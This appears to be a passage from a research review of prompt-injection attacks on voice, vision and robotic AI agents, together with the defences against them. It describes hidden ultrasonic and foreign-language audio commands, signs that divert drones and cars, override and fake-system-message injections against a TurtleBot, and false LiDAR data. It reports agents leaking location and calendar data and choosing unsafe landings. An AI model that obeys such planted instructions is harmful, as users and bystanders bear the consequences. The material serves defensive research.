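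The 11 agents ran in a sandbox with more than 50 tools, so no real money was moved and no private files left a real device. Another language model, Qwen-Max, judged an attack successful if the agent's response and tool calls followed the attacker's command. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, and the last column shows the effect of the researchers' defence, CADV.

| Disguise | Gemini 3 Pro | All 11 agents | All 11 with CADV |
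|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, as in DolphinAttack | 92.0% | 81.6% | 34.0% |
| Other high frequencies | 86.5% | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Pulses | 91.0% | 75.5% | 25.1% |
| Noise texture | 74.0% | 49.0% | 6.2% |
| Scrambled spectrum | 66.0% | 33.0% | 2.3% |
| Inverted spectrum | 26.0% | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Whisper | 16.0% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Foreign language | 90.5% | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| Dialect | 70.5% | 56.2% | 18.8% |
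| Changed speed | 78.5% | 42.3% | 20.4% |
| Average | 69.1% | 49.4% | 13.9% |

The preview version of Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable agent, with an average attack success rate of 69.10%. GPT-4o-audio averaged 49.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 27.0%. But Flash-Lite completed only 42% of users' requests even without an attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so its low rate may be partly due to a general difficulty following instructions. Google and OpenAI have since released newer audio models, which the study didn't test.

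Under attack, Gemini 3 Pro still completed 41% of users' requests. Since 41% and 69.1% add up to more than 100%, it must have done both the user's task and the attacker's in at least a tenth of cases. A user who got what they asked for would have less reason to suspect an attack.

These rates come from digitally mixed sound. In a real room, an ultrasonic command also has to pass through a loudspeaker, the air and a microphone, so the high rates for inaudible speech need the most caution. Liu, Li and colleagues therefore also ran physical tests. At half a metre, average success was 69% with the sound source directly in front of the device and 28% with it at a right angle. On three further models, foreign-language commands worked in 10 of 12 cases at distances of two to five metres.

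The researchers also asked 20 volunteers from their laboratory to talk to a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, while hidden commands played. Inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time and the volunteers seldom noticed them, but the attack used equipment that included a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic speaker. The noise-like commands often worked, though people tended to notice the noise. People might also notice a voice speaking a dialect or foreign language without understanding it. In a separate demonstration, the phone texted the user's live location to the attacker.

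### How CADV separates the speakers

CADV, short for Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification, examines the sound before the agent acts on it. It first splits the recording into two tracks, one for the dominant voice and one for whatever else might be speech. If the second track is loud enough to matter, CADV computes a vector for each voice that represents how it sounds, and measures the similarity of the two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. A low value suggests two different people. Finally, a speech recogniser checks whether the second track contains meaningful words, to avoid raising the alarm over laughter or a cough. CADV blocks the input only if all three conditions hold:

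block = (second track is loud enough) and (voices differ) and (second track has meaningful words)

Across the ten disguises, this defence cut the average attack success rate from 49% to 14%. Two defences that only added warnings to the prompt worked less well in a comparison on one model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash. Such warnings take effect only after the model has received the mixed sound.

CADV doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice, which makes it practical for a device that many people use, but it also can't tell which voice is the user's. It treats two people talking as suspicious, which is often wrong. With background sound from stations, traffic, buses and parks, it blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests, but this rose to 14% with cafeteria sound and 35% with meeting-room sound. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest asking the user for confirmation in such cases, and acknowledge that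 this would be a burden. An attacker could also replay or clone the user's voice so that the two tracks match, a weakness the researchers list but didn't test. And if the attacker speaks while the user is silent, CADV has no second voice to compare.

### Noise that nobody hears as words

An attacker with a model's weights can, without using speech, compute a sound that makes the model produce chosen text, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did in 2023. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, tested whether such a sound still works when played through the air. They played computed noise from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio.

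The noise worked in as many as ten out of ten runs when it was prepared to withstand the distortions of a real room, but never worked without that preparation. Telling the model to ignore background noise made no difference. However, success meant only that the model wrote out the attacker's text, such as the phrase that wakes the assistant. The model had no calendar or bank account to act on.

The recorded noise also stopped working after a slight change to the recording's sample rate, or after the recording was passed through EnCodec, a program that compresses audio. Sadasivan and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew of these defences could prepare noise to survive them, but they didn't test this.

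AudioHijack, an attack by Chen, Wang and colleagues, is delivered in audio files and is harder to notice. It changes an existing recording in a way that resembles the natural echo of a room. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's request. The researchers computed each change using 100 requests and tested it on 100 others. Across 13 open models, the average success rate was between 79% and 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. The researchers also tried to make three models with tools read the user's calendar and email its contents to the attacker, which succeeded in 95%, 83% and 59% of attempts. The model with the lowest rate, Voxtral-Mini, often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

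The attack is less effective on longer recordings, but it still works. When it changed 15 seconds of audio, its success rate against the smallest model was 97% in a one-minute recording and 58% in a ten-minute one. Changing 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the rate to 89%.

AudioHijack also worked on hosted voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. Recordings that had already succeeded on an open model triggered unauthorised tool calls in 58% of attempts on Microsoft's agent and 65% and 41% on two of Mistral's. Microsoft's agent and the first of Mistral's have openly available counterparts, on which the attacker had prepared the recordings. Mistral's second agent used a different language model but the same audio encoder. These similarities make the result hard to compare with Chen, Tsai and colleagues' tests, in which pixel changes hardly ever transferred to commercial models.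 The result is a warning about products built on open models, but it provides little evidence about models whose makers keep every part secret. The researchers sent their files through the companies' programming interfaces and never played them aloud.

### Deciding who is speaking

When an agent fetches a web page, its software can label which text came from the page and which came from the user, although the model doesn't always act on those labels. It can label an uploaded recording in the same way. A live microphone, however, combines all the sounds that reach it into a single signal, including both the user's command and the attacker's. The system has to work out who said which words before it can label any of them as data.

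*MSI-Bench* tests this ability in more recent models, though without attackers. Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 1,152 short scenes in English and Mandarin in which two or three people talk near an assistant. In one type of scene, someone requests an action that only another speaker may authorise. In English, GPT Realtime 2.1 at its highest reasoning setting handled 86.5% of these scenes correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.0%, and the small open model Gemma 4-12B 42.7%.

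To find out why models failed, the researchers replaced the sound with a transcript that named each speaker. Gemma's score rose to 84.4%, so its main problem was hearing who had said what. The two Gemini models gained at most about 10 percentage points, and still failed 10% to 22% of the scenes in this test and a related one on keeping secrets. They identified the speaker correctly but sometimes misjudged what that person was entitled to. Some open models also treated silence as consent, going ahead in 29% of cases with sound and 33% with transcripts when the person in charge had expressed no view.

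Models also often reply when nobody is talking to them. Xiong and colleagues cut some conversations off while people were still talking to each other, when the right response was silence. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered anyway in 21.5% of these cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 48.2%. An agent that mistakes other people's conversation for a request can go wrong even if nobody has hidden a command in the audio.

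One remedy is to train models to rely more on how a voice sounds than on the words, as Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to do with altered audio in *HEAR Who Said What*. *Still Between Us?* (2026) includes a test with misleading wording, in which a model can tell how many people are speaking only from the sound. Relying on the words is a security risk because an attacker chooses them. In Ye and colleagues' experiments with text, models attributed a passage to the user because it was written in the user's style, and a spoken command worded like the next part of the user's request could exploit a similar tendency.

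Perfect voice recognition would solve only part of the problem. A user might read a stranger's message aloud, so that the system hears the stranger's instruction in the user's voice. A guest might be allowed to turn on the lights but not to unlock the door. The system therefore needs rules about what each person may ask for, as well as a way to tell people apart.

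## What happens when robots, drones and cars read instructions in their surroundings?

A sign can change how a robot controlled by a vision-language model moves. The robot's camera takes a picture that includes the sign, and the model interprets the picture together with the robot's task. The model chooses an action, such as stopping or picking up an object, and ordinary software called a controller converts this choice into motor commands. The controller has no information about why the model chose the action, so the robot carries it out even if the sign changed the choice.

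An attacker can give a robot instructions with a printed sheet placed where its camera will see it. The attacker needs no password or network connection, because the camera delivers the text to the model.

*Not What You Asked For* tested whether stickers in simulated homes could make a robot fetch the wrong object. Each sticker showed only the name of the object the robot had to fetch. When a sticker was near a different object, CLIP could give that object the name on the sticker, and the robot's software stored the wrong label in a 3D map of the home. The label stayed in the map after the sticker had left the camera's view, so the robot could go on to pick up and deliver the wrong object. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes. The researchers selected these from 1,199 episodes because the robot often failed even without an attack, which would have made it hard to tell whether the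 stickers had caused a failure. They had also added CLIP to the robot because its original object detector wasn't susceptible to written labels, so the result applies only to robots that recognise objects as CLIP does.

The stickers contained no instructions, but a model that understands whole sentences can also follow instructions written on a sign. It can't ignore all writing, because a car has to obey stop signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) points out that a perception module, which turns sensor data into input for the rest of the system, processes both legitimate signs and malicious text as pixels, with no information about where they came from or how far to trust them.

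### Signs for drones and cars

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed signs to mislead four kinds of machine:

- A drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the attacker wanted it to choose the crowded one.
- A driving system called DriveLM had to choose an action in street scenes where a wrong choice could cause a collision.
- A drone running a tracking system called CloudTrack was looking for a police car, and the attacker labelled a different car as the target.
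- A small robotic car had to stop behind an obstacle, and the attacker wanted it to drive on.

The researchers tested GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL2.5 8B. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The figures for the first three settings come from images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
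|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often chose the attacker's action even without a sign. In the driving test, the sign added only about 18 percentage points to its rate of wrong answers.

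The researchers used printed signs only with the robotic car. For the other settings, they inserted signs digitally into photographs of real streets or simulator images. They tested the car on pictures from its own camera, taken in different light and with the objects in different positions. The percentages measure how often the model gave the command to drive on, not how often a moving car would have crashed.

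In one further test, run in a flight simulator, the model's answer did determine where a drone landed. Without a sign, the drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. A sign claiming that the debris-covered roof was safe diverted the drone there in 92% of runs. All of these runs repeated the same flight path, with some changes in light and angle, so they show only that the sign worked reliably in one situation.

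In one explanation from the robotic car test, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that going forward was safe. If that explanation reflects how the model decided, better object detection would not have helped, because the model already had the right information about the obstacle and gave the sign more weight.

GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite some signs telling it to go. The choice of words mattered more than the sign's appearance, although appearance could also make a large difference. In the landing test, well-chosen words in a plain style misled GPT-4o in 25.5% of cases, and adjusting the appearance as well raised this to 72.8%. An attractive design with poorly chosen words misled it in only 6.3%.

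An attacker also has to plan for a camera whose exact position is unknown. Signs designed for a single view of the roofs succeeded in 84% of cases on that view but only 48% on new images. A sign designed to work across many views succeeded in 73% of cases on the images used to design it and 71% on new ones.

Computed pixel patterns did much worse than words here. Burbano and colleagues tried one on the landing task, with full access to another model, LLaVA. It succeeded in 10% of cases when it covered most of the landing area, and in 40% when it filled 64% of the image. Dai and colleagues had achieved far higher success rates with pixel changes on web pages. This may be because a screenshot looks almost the same every time, whereas a pattern on a roof has to work from many distances and angles.

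Some of CHAI's signs contained false claims but no orders, like the false statements about bleeding in the surgical videos. The label on the decoy car said what kind of car it was, and the sign in the flight simulator said a roof was safe.

### When the attacker doesn't know the task

Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the developer's instructions to the model and could test signs on the model beforehand. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, studied a harder case, in which the attacker couldn't query the target system and didn't know what its user would ask. The attacker did know the system's name and used it on the signs. In a small preliminary experiment, text addressed to the model by name was more likely to change its answer.

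The researchers first tested ten models in two simulators, one of a city and one of indoor spaces. The models had to answer questions, plan tasks or give directions. Most success rates were above 70%. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest, at 16% to 35%, which Ling and colleagues think may be because it is worse at reading text in images.

In the physical experiments, a wheeled vehicle with a camera drove through an office, another building and an outdoor area, and sent pictures to a server that controlled its movement. The researchers put signs on ordinary objects, such as paper bags and posters. Success rates on navigation tasks ranged from 80% to 98% across six models.

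These rates are high, but the criterion for success was loose. An attack counted as successful if the target word appeared anywhere in the model's output, so a reply that repeated the word while rejecting the instruction would have qualified. The rates also don't measure where the vehicle went.

Distance and angle made a large difference. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 93% of cases at one metre, 70% at four metres and 36% at five. When the camera viewed the sign at 60 degrees, the rate was 12%, compared with 61% and 76% in the two simulators. The simulations therefore seem to have overstated the attack's robustness. But a vehicle driving towards a sign gets a larger and clearer view, so an attack that fails at five metres may work a moment later. Darkness did little to prevent the attack, which still succeeded in 55% to 97% of cases at night.

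People could usually read the signs that worked, and attacks failed most often in conditions where people found text harder to read, so a bystander might notice an attack. Burbano and colleagues showed that GPT-4o could also follow signs in Chinese, Spanish or a mixture of Spanish and English, which fewer people nearby might understand. In tests by Ling and colleagues, the effect of switching languages varied by model. Attack success against GPT-4o fell from 95% in English to 87% or 88% in three other languages, while against GPT-4 Turbo it fell from 98% to between 19% and 24%.

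Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, tested robots that had no task when they encountered a harmful instruction. They call this an indirect environmental jailbreak, because the text has to get past the model's safety rules as well as pass for a command. They ran the study in simulated homes and overlaid the text digitally on the camera images. They used 3,957 harmful instructions, such as commands to break objects, hurt living things or invade someone's privacy, and GPT-4o judged whether the responses were harmful. Across six models, the attack's success rate ranged from 21% against Claude 3.5 to 75% against Qwen3-VL, with 59% against GPT-4o.

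In one comparison, the researchers gave a model identically worded harmful instructions as ordinary prompts and as text in the scene. The instructions succeeded in 29% of cases as prompts and 57% as text in the scene. The model's safety training may have covered typed requests better than writing on a wall. This result seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' suggestion that models tend to treat writing in a picture as data, but a robot may be easier to command when it has no other task. The user had always asked for something else in Chen and colleagues' tests, while here the text on the wall was the only instruction the robot received.

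Li and colleagues also tested text meant to stop robots from doing legitimate work. The text cut GPT-4o's success rate at planning household tasks from 53% to 13%. DeepSeek-VL2's rate fell only from 12% to 10%, but it rarely succeeded even without the text. The researchers left tests on real robots to future work.

### Why GPT-4o looks safer in one study than in the others

All three of these studies tested GPT-4o, and overall success rates against it ranged from 59% to 98%. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) later found a lower rate with printed notes. The researchers put the notes on a table with a robot arm, plastic fruit and vegetables, and three coloured baskets. They photographed the table from above and asked three models to plan how to sort the items. The arm never moved. In 1,800 attack trials per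 model, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction never led to the outcome an attacker wanted.

The lower rates partly reflect the choice of notes. Samarakoon and colleagues wrote 20 notes and did not search for better versions. Five looked like ordinary labels and never worked, while notes that claimed official authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials against GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the user's command. An average over all 20 therefore understates the risk from an attacker who can find out which kind works and use only that kind. The models also had a definite request from the user in every trial, and an attack counted as successful only if the plan matched the attacker's choice of basket and, for some notes, of item.

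Attacks on the robot succeeded more often when the user gave a fuller command. With Gemini, the success rate was 41% when the user spelled out the sorting rule, compared with 21% for a shorter command. Notes that proposed a different rule had never worked with the shorter commands, but the fuller command included an explicit rule for them to replace.

The study also helps explain why models differ. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its written reasoning. The researchers could therefore split the success rate into two parts:

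success rate ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model complies, if it mentions the note)

GPT-4o mentioned the note 35.1% of the time and complied in 76.7% of those cases, so it did both about 27% of the time. Gemini mentioned the note more often (52.1%) but then complied less often (56.4%), for a similar overall rate of about 29%. Qwen3-VL-32B was lower on both measures, at 24.2% and 20.7%. A model that resists attacks mainly because it overlooks notes might become more vulnerable as its vision improves. However, a model can read a note without mentioning it, so the mention rate is only a rough measure of what it noticed.

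A dangerous plan may not lead to a dangerous movement. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, surveyed 58 records of attacks and warn that measuring an attack's success by the model's text output overstates the physical risk. The robot may lack the necessary skill or be unable to reach the object, or a collision check may stop it. *AgentHijack* found a similar gap on computers between a model's output and its effect. But a robot's small error can also grow, because a wrong movement changes what the camera sees next, which can lead to another wrong movement.

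### Text and speech on the same robot

Sensors are hard to compare across studies because the robots, models and goals differ. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested three sensor channels (text read by a camera, speech, and distances from LiDAR) on one simulated robot, a small wheeled research model called TurtleBot3. The robot's programs exchanged messages through ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots.

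The system transcribed both camera and speech input into text. A language model read the text and chose an action from a fixed set, and a controller then set the robot's speed and direction. In a normal run, a label directed the robot to one zone. In an attack, the label also carried text meant to send the robot to a different zone.

Dorzhiev tested three forms of attack. The first openly told the model to disregard its earlier instructions, the second imitated a system message on a new line, and the third imitated the markers that some models use to separate parts of a conversation. The table shows the share of 100 runs in which the robot followed the attacker's instruction.

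| Model | Approximate size (parameters) | Open override | False system message | Imitated markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

The attacks' success rate did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The 4-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models failed every time, while two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters resisted the open override completely. Dorzhiev suggests that their training taught them to recognise phrases typical of such attacks, which would explain why other forms still worked. The experiment shows that a large model isn't necessarily safe, but it can't isolate the effect of size because it tested only one model of each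 size, and the models came from different families and were trained in different ways.

The robot's design may also have raised the rates. The robot was supposed to take its destination from the label, so the attacker's text conflicted only with other text in the same place. In the robot arm experiments, by contrast, the model received the user's request separately from the note.

A perfect score in five runs is weak evidence that an attack always works. For one cell in the table, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the text with imitated markers in all five runs, but in 100 runs the rate was 61%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 71%. If the true rate is 61%, five independent runs will all succeed about 8% of the time (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08).

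To get the 61% figure, Dorzhiev counted 15 of the 100 runs as failed attacks because the model's service took too long to reply. Without them, the attack succeeded in 61 of 85 runs, or 72%. That is still well below 100%, but some of the original drop came from slow servers rather than the model's resistance.

Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs, along with a confidence interval. More runs of the same text measure how reliably that text works, but not how vulnerable the model is to other texts. In 12 of the 15 combinations in the table, all 100 runs had the same result, so testing more wordings would have been more informative there. Dorzhiev's filter, for example, blocked the known attacks but let through about 10% of trials with disguised ones.

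For the speech channel, Dorzhiev converted the three attack texts into synthetic speech and transcribed the recordings with Whisper, a speech recogniser. This test covered only DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 30 runs for each text. The first two texts succeeded in every run, and the third succeeded in all but one, which timed out.

In the third result, the transcription was very poor, with a word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words relative to the length of the original) of 91.7%. Whisper had turned the imitated markers into stray words, but the reference to the attacker's destination survived, and that was enough for the attack to work. The garbled version succeeded more often than the original text, so the markers can't have been essential. An attack that depends on meaning can survive transcription errors that would ruin one that depends on exact symbols.

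This test fed the recordings straight into Whisper instead of playing them in a room with background noise or another person talking, so it left out the hardest part of attacking a robot by sound. Each text also had only one transcription, which all 30 runs reused.

### False distances that contained no instruction

LiDAR readings normally contain no words, but in this robot a program divided the 360 readings into eight directions and wrote a short description of which directions were clear and which were blocked. Another program inserted this description into the language model's system prompt, where developers normally put their own trusted instructions. The model then decided whether to go forward, turn or stop.

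Dorzhiev sent three sets of false readings through this system, again with 30 runs each on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the readings showed an obstacle only in front, the robot turned left. When they showed obstacles on every side, it stopped. It also stopped when seven directions appeared blocked and the way ahead was clear. The robot did what the attacker wanted in all 90 runs.

None of the readings contained an instruction to stop or turn, so a model trained to reject every instruction from its surroundings would have had none to reject. In the first two cases, the robot's response would have been reasonable if the obstacles had been real. Dorzhiev includes this attack in a broad definition of prompt injection but describes it more precisely as context poisoning. In the terms of Liu, Guo and colleagues, the attacker corrupts information about the state of the world, whereas someone who puts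 up a sign relies on the robot reading the text correctly and giving it too much authority. Defending against corrupted information requires some way to check whether it is true, such as comparing it with another sensor or with earlier readings. Dorzhiev found no sign of such a check in the model's decisions.

The perfect score is weak evidence that an outsider could do this easily. The experiment was a simulation that tested only one model on this channel, and a program supplied the false data directly instead of using live readings from the simulated LiDAR. The attacker also needed access to the robot's internal messages, and anyone with that access could have sent commands straight to the motors.

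Dorzhiev acknowledges this and argues that false readings would be harder to detect. A monitor for unusual motor commands would detect only a normal response to an obstacle, and each movement would appear justified in the robot's logs. ROS 2 can authenticate the programs that send messages, which would block this route. Authentication would not help if someone fooled the LiDAR with false light signals, because the readings would then come from a legitimate sensor.

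## Can models be trained to ignore such instructions, or filters catch them?

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions from strangers, or change how it represents outside material so that a web page no longer resembles a request. They can also add separate programs that look for attacks in what the model receives or for suspicious actions it takes. These defences are meant for instructions in signs, pop-ups and hidden voices, and would not have helped the robot with the false LiDAR readings, which contained no instruction to ignore or detect.

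### Training a model to rank or ignore instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and others at OpenAI trained a model to rank instructions by source. The developer's rules come first, then the user's message, then web pages and other tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. They generated examples in which a tool result contained an injected instruction, and trained the model to answer as if the instruction were not there.

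Ranking instructions by source works only if the system can identify the source. When a user uploads a picture that a stranger made, the picture arrives as part of the user's message, so a model that ranks instructions strictly by their position would give any writing in the picture the user's authority.

StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and others published in 2025, is stricter because it gives data no authority. Short for "structured queries", it imitates the parameterised queries that protect databases. Software puts the instruction and the data into separate fields, marks the fields with reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. The researchers then trained the model on examples in which the data contained an instruction and the correct answer ignored it. StruQ relies on this training to keep the model from following instructions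 in the data, whereas a database engine enforces the separation itself.

SecAlign, from several of the same researchers, keeps the separate fields but trains the model on pairs of answers, one following the user's request and the other following the injected instruction. Training makes the first more probable relative to the second, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to do. Chen later led the *Repeat-After-Me* study of image attacks.

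### Marking data inside the model

Developers can also mark outside material more thoroughly. With spotlighting, which Hines and others proposed in 2024, they can put a special character between all the words of a web page and tell the model that anything marked this way is data. This is easy with text, but a picture has no words to mark until a program transcribes it.

ASIDE, by Zverev and others (2025), builds the mark into the model. Normally a word starts out as the same vector whether it appears in a request or on a web page. ASIDE rotates the vectors of all tokens in the data by a fixed 90 degrees, so that every word has two versions. If E(w) is the vector for the word w and R is the rotation, then:

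word in an instruction = E(w)  
word in data = R · E(w)

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the words in the data keep their relations to each other, and the model can still understand them with further training. Ordinary software selects which tokens to rotate, so an attacker can't avoid the rotation by imitating the user's style. ASIDE is also meant to leave a much stronger trace in the model's internal activity than role markers do, because it marks every token.

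But both kinds of vector pass through the same layers, and nothing guarantees that a rotated command has no effect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that image vectors already occupy a different region from text vectors, yet later models have often followed instructions written in pictures. A difference between the vectors is of little use unless the model has also learned to treat them differently.

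### Detectors and guards around the model

A detector inspects material before the model acts on it. WARD, for example, is a small vision-language model that receives the user's task, a screenshot and the page's code, and classifies the page as malicious or harmless. SnapGuard, which is simpler, measures how sharply the pixels change across a screenshot and uses optical character recognition to look for phrases that urge the reader to act.

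DeAction is a guard that checks each action before the agent takes it. It compares the action with the user's request, using the current screenshot and a summary of earlier steps, and blocks actions that don't fit. This can work even when an attack looks innocent, because the guard doesn't need to recognise the attack. But it has to judge what the user would want, and most tasks involve steps that the user never mentioned.

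Many detectors and guards are themselves models that process the attacker's material, so an attacker who knows about one can try to fool both it and the model it protects.

### ERASE, a method for images, sound and video

StruQ and SecAlign were designed for text. Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) developed a training method for other media in *Erase the Injected Region*. They were concerned that existing defences can teach a model to reject an attack but also disrupt its use of the picture or recording that contains it. For example, someone who asks what is making a noise in a recording needs the model to use the rest of the recording even if part of it contains an attack.

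The method, called ERASE, uses training examples in which the researchers know exactly where the injection is. In images, it was a block of black text on white beside the picture. In recordings, it was inserted synthetic speech, and in videos, it was a clip of white text on black. The researchers made a second copy of each file and blanked out only the injection, with a white patch, silence or black frames, so the file kept its original length or layout.

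Two copies of the same model then process the two files. The teacher, which never changes, receives the erased file. The student receives the attacked file and writes an answer. A language model chooses each token by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. At each point in the student's answer, the researchers compare the student's probabilities with those of the teacher after the same words. Training then brings the student closer to the teacher by reducing this quantity:

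loss = average over tokens of KL( teacher with erased file ‖ student with attacked file )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose only two words are possible, and the teacher gives the first one 90% while the student gives it 10%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If the injection doesn't affect the next word, the teacher's and student's probabilities already match, so there is nothing to correct at that point.

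Because the student writes the answers, training corrects the mistakes the student actually makes. Once trained, the student runs without the teacher, and nobody has to find or erase the injection.

Hong and colleagues tested ERASE on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model. The test injections asked for random strings of text, unlike those used in training. The table shows the smaller model's results on attacked files. "Correct" is the share of the user's questions that the model answered correctly, and "obeys" is the share of attempts in which it followed the injection at least partly.

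| Defence | Sound: correct | Sound: obeys | Images: correct | Images: obeys | Video: correct | Video: obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 18.4% | 42.6% | 4.8% | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Defensive system prompt | 28.6% | 10.2% | 44.2% | 4.4% | 15.1% | 38.2% |
| ARGUS | 33.1% | 0.1% | 49.8% | 0.0% | 36.8% | 0.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 54.0% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.1% |
| SecOPD | 58.5% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 0.0% | 36.6% | 0.0% |
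| ERASE | 60.1% | 0.0% | 54.1% | 0.0% | 39.4% | 0.0% |

Without attacks or defences, the model answered 60.6% of questions correctly for sound, 51.7% for images and 38.0% for video. ERASE therefore restored the model's normal performance. The zeros for images are only a small improvement, though, because the undefended model obeyed just 4.8% of those injections.

The sound attack lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points, although the model followed the attack's instructions only 18% of the time. Much of the harm must therefore have come from the attack disrupting the model in other ways. ARGUS, an earlier defence that adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs and filters its output, almost always stopped the model from following the instructions but prevented little of the other disruption.

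Hong and colleagues measured this remaining influence by comparing a model's probabilities for the attacked file with its probabilities for the erased one. For sound, the average divergence was 6.26 with no defence, 5.15 with ARGUS, 0.43 with Meta-SecAlign (a later version of SecAlign) and 0.0095 with ERASE. The model obeyed about equally often with all three defences, so obedience rates alone would not have shown the differences between them.

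ARGUS also performed poorly on ordinary tasks. Its version for sound rejected 96% of the model's answers to a set of school maths problems that contained no attack. With ERASE, average accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. Meta-SecAlign did slightly better than ERASE on those benchmarks but worse on attacked files.

The closest competitor was SecOPD, which uses similar training and was designed for text. It also reached zero for all three media, and with the larger model it scored slightly higher than ERASE on attacked sound (64.2% to 63.4%). Most of the benefit seems to come from this general kind of training, but the erased file still helps preserve other abilities. When the researchers instead gave the teacher the original recording, with no gap where the injection would have been, the student's word error rate on speech transcription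 rose to 22%, compared with 9% for ERASE.

The researchers in this study tested only attacks fixed in advance, not adaptive ones. ERASE also relies on training examples in which the injection occupies its own part of the input. When an attacker plays a command underneath the user's voice, as Liu, Li and colleagues did, blanking out the command would also blank out the user's words.

### What developers' own tests show

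The strongest evidence for optimism comes from commercial models, mainly from Anthropic, which has published the most detailed figures. When VentureBeat compared three developers in February 2026, OpenAI had published benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 but not how often repeated attacks succeeded, and Google had described only relative improvements in Gemini 3.

VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the capabilities and safety report released with the model. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking (written reasoning before it acts), a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

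These last two figures exactly match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic used 14 computer-use scenarios for its later models. If it used 14 here too, one scenario more or less would change the result by about 7 percentage points. The figures also suggest that success depended heavily on the scenario. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one attempt in 20 would succeed in 98% of scenarios, but in some scenarios all 200 attempts failed.

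By July, the results were much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares four models on two tests that involve screens. In the computer-use test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. In the browser test, professional testers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. All models used extended thinking.

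| Model | Computer use: attempts | Computer use: scenarios | Browser: attempts | Browser: scenarios | Browser with auto mode: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

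Only the last column includes safeguards. In auto mode, probes check incoming tool results for injected instructions, and a classifier blocks outgoing tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attacker has to defeat both separately. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 1,290 attempts with thinking or in another 1,290 without it, though the true success rate could still be above zero. Anthropic doesn't report whether the testers could practise against auto mode itself.

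It's unclear how far these results apply to images. The computer-use test is more visual than the browser test, since the model worked directly with a graphical interface. In the browser test, the models met the attacks "via screenshots or page reads". Anthropic doesn't give separate figures for the two, so a model could do very well on that test mainly by resisting attacks it read as text.

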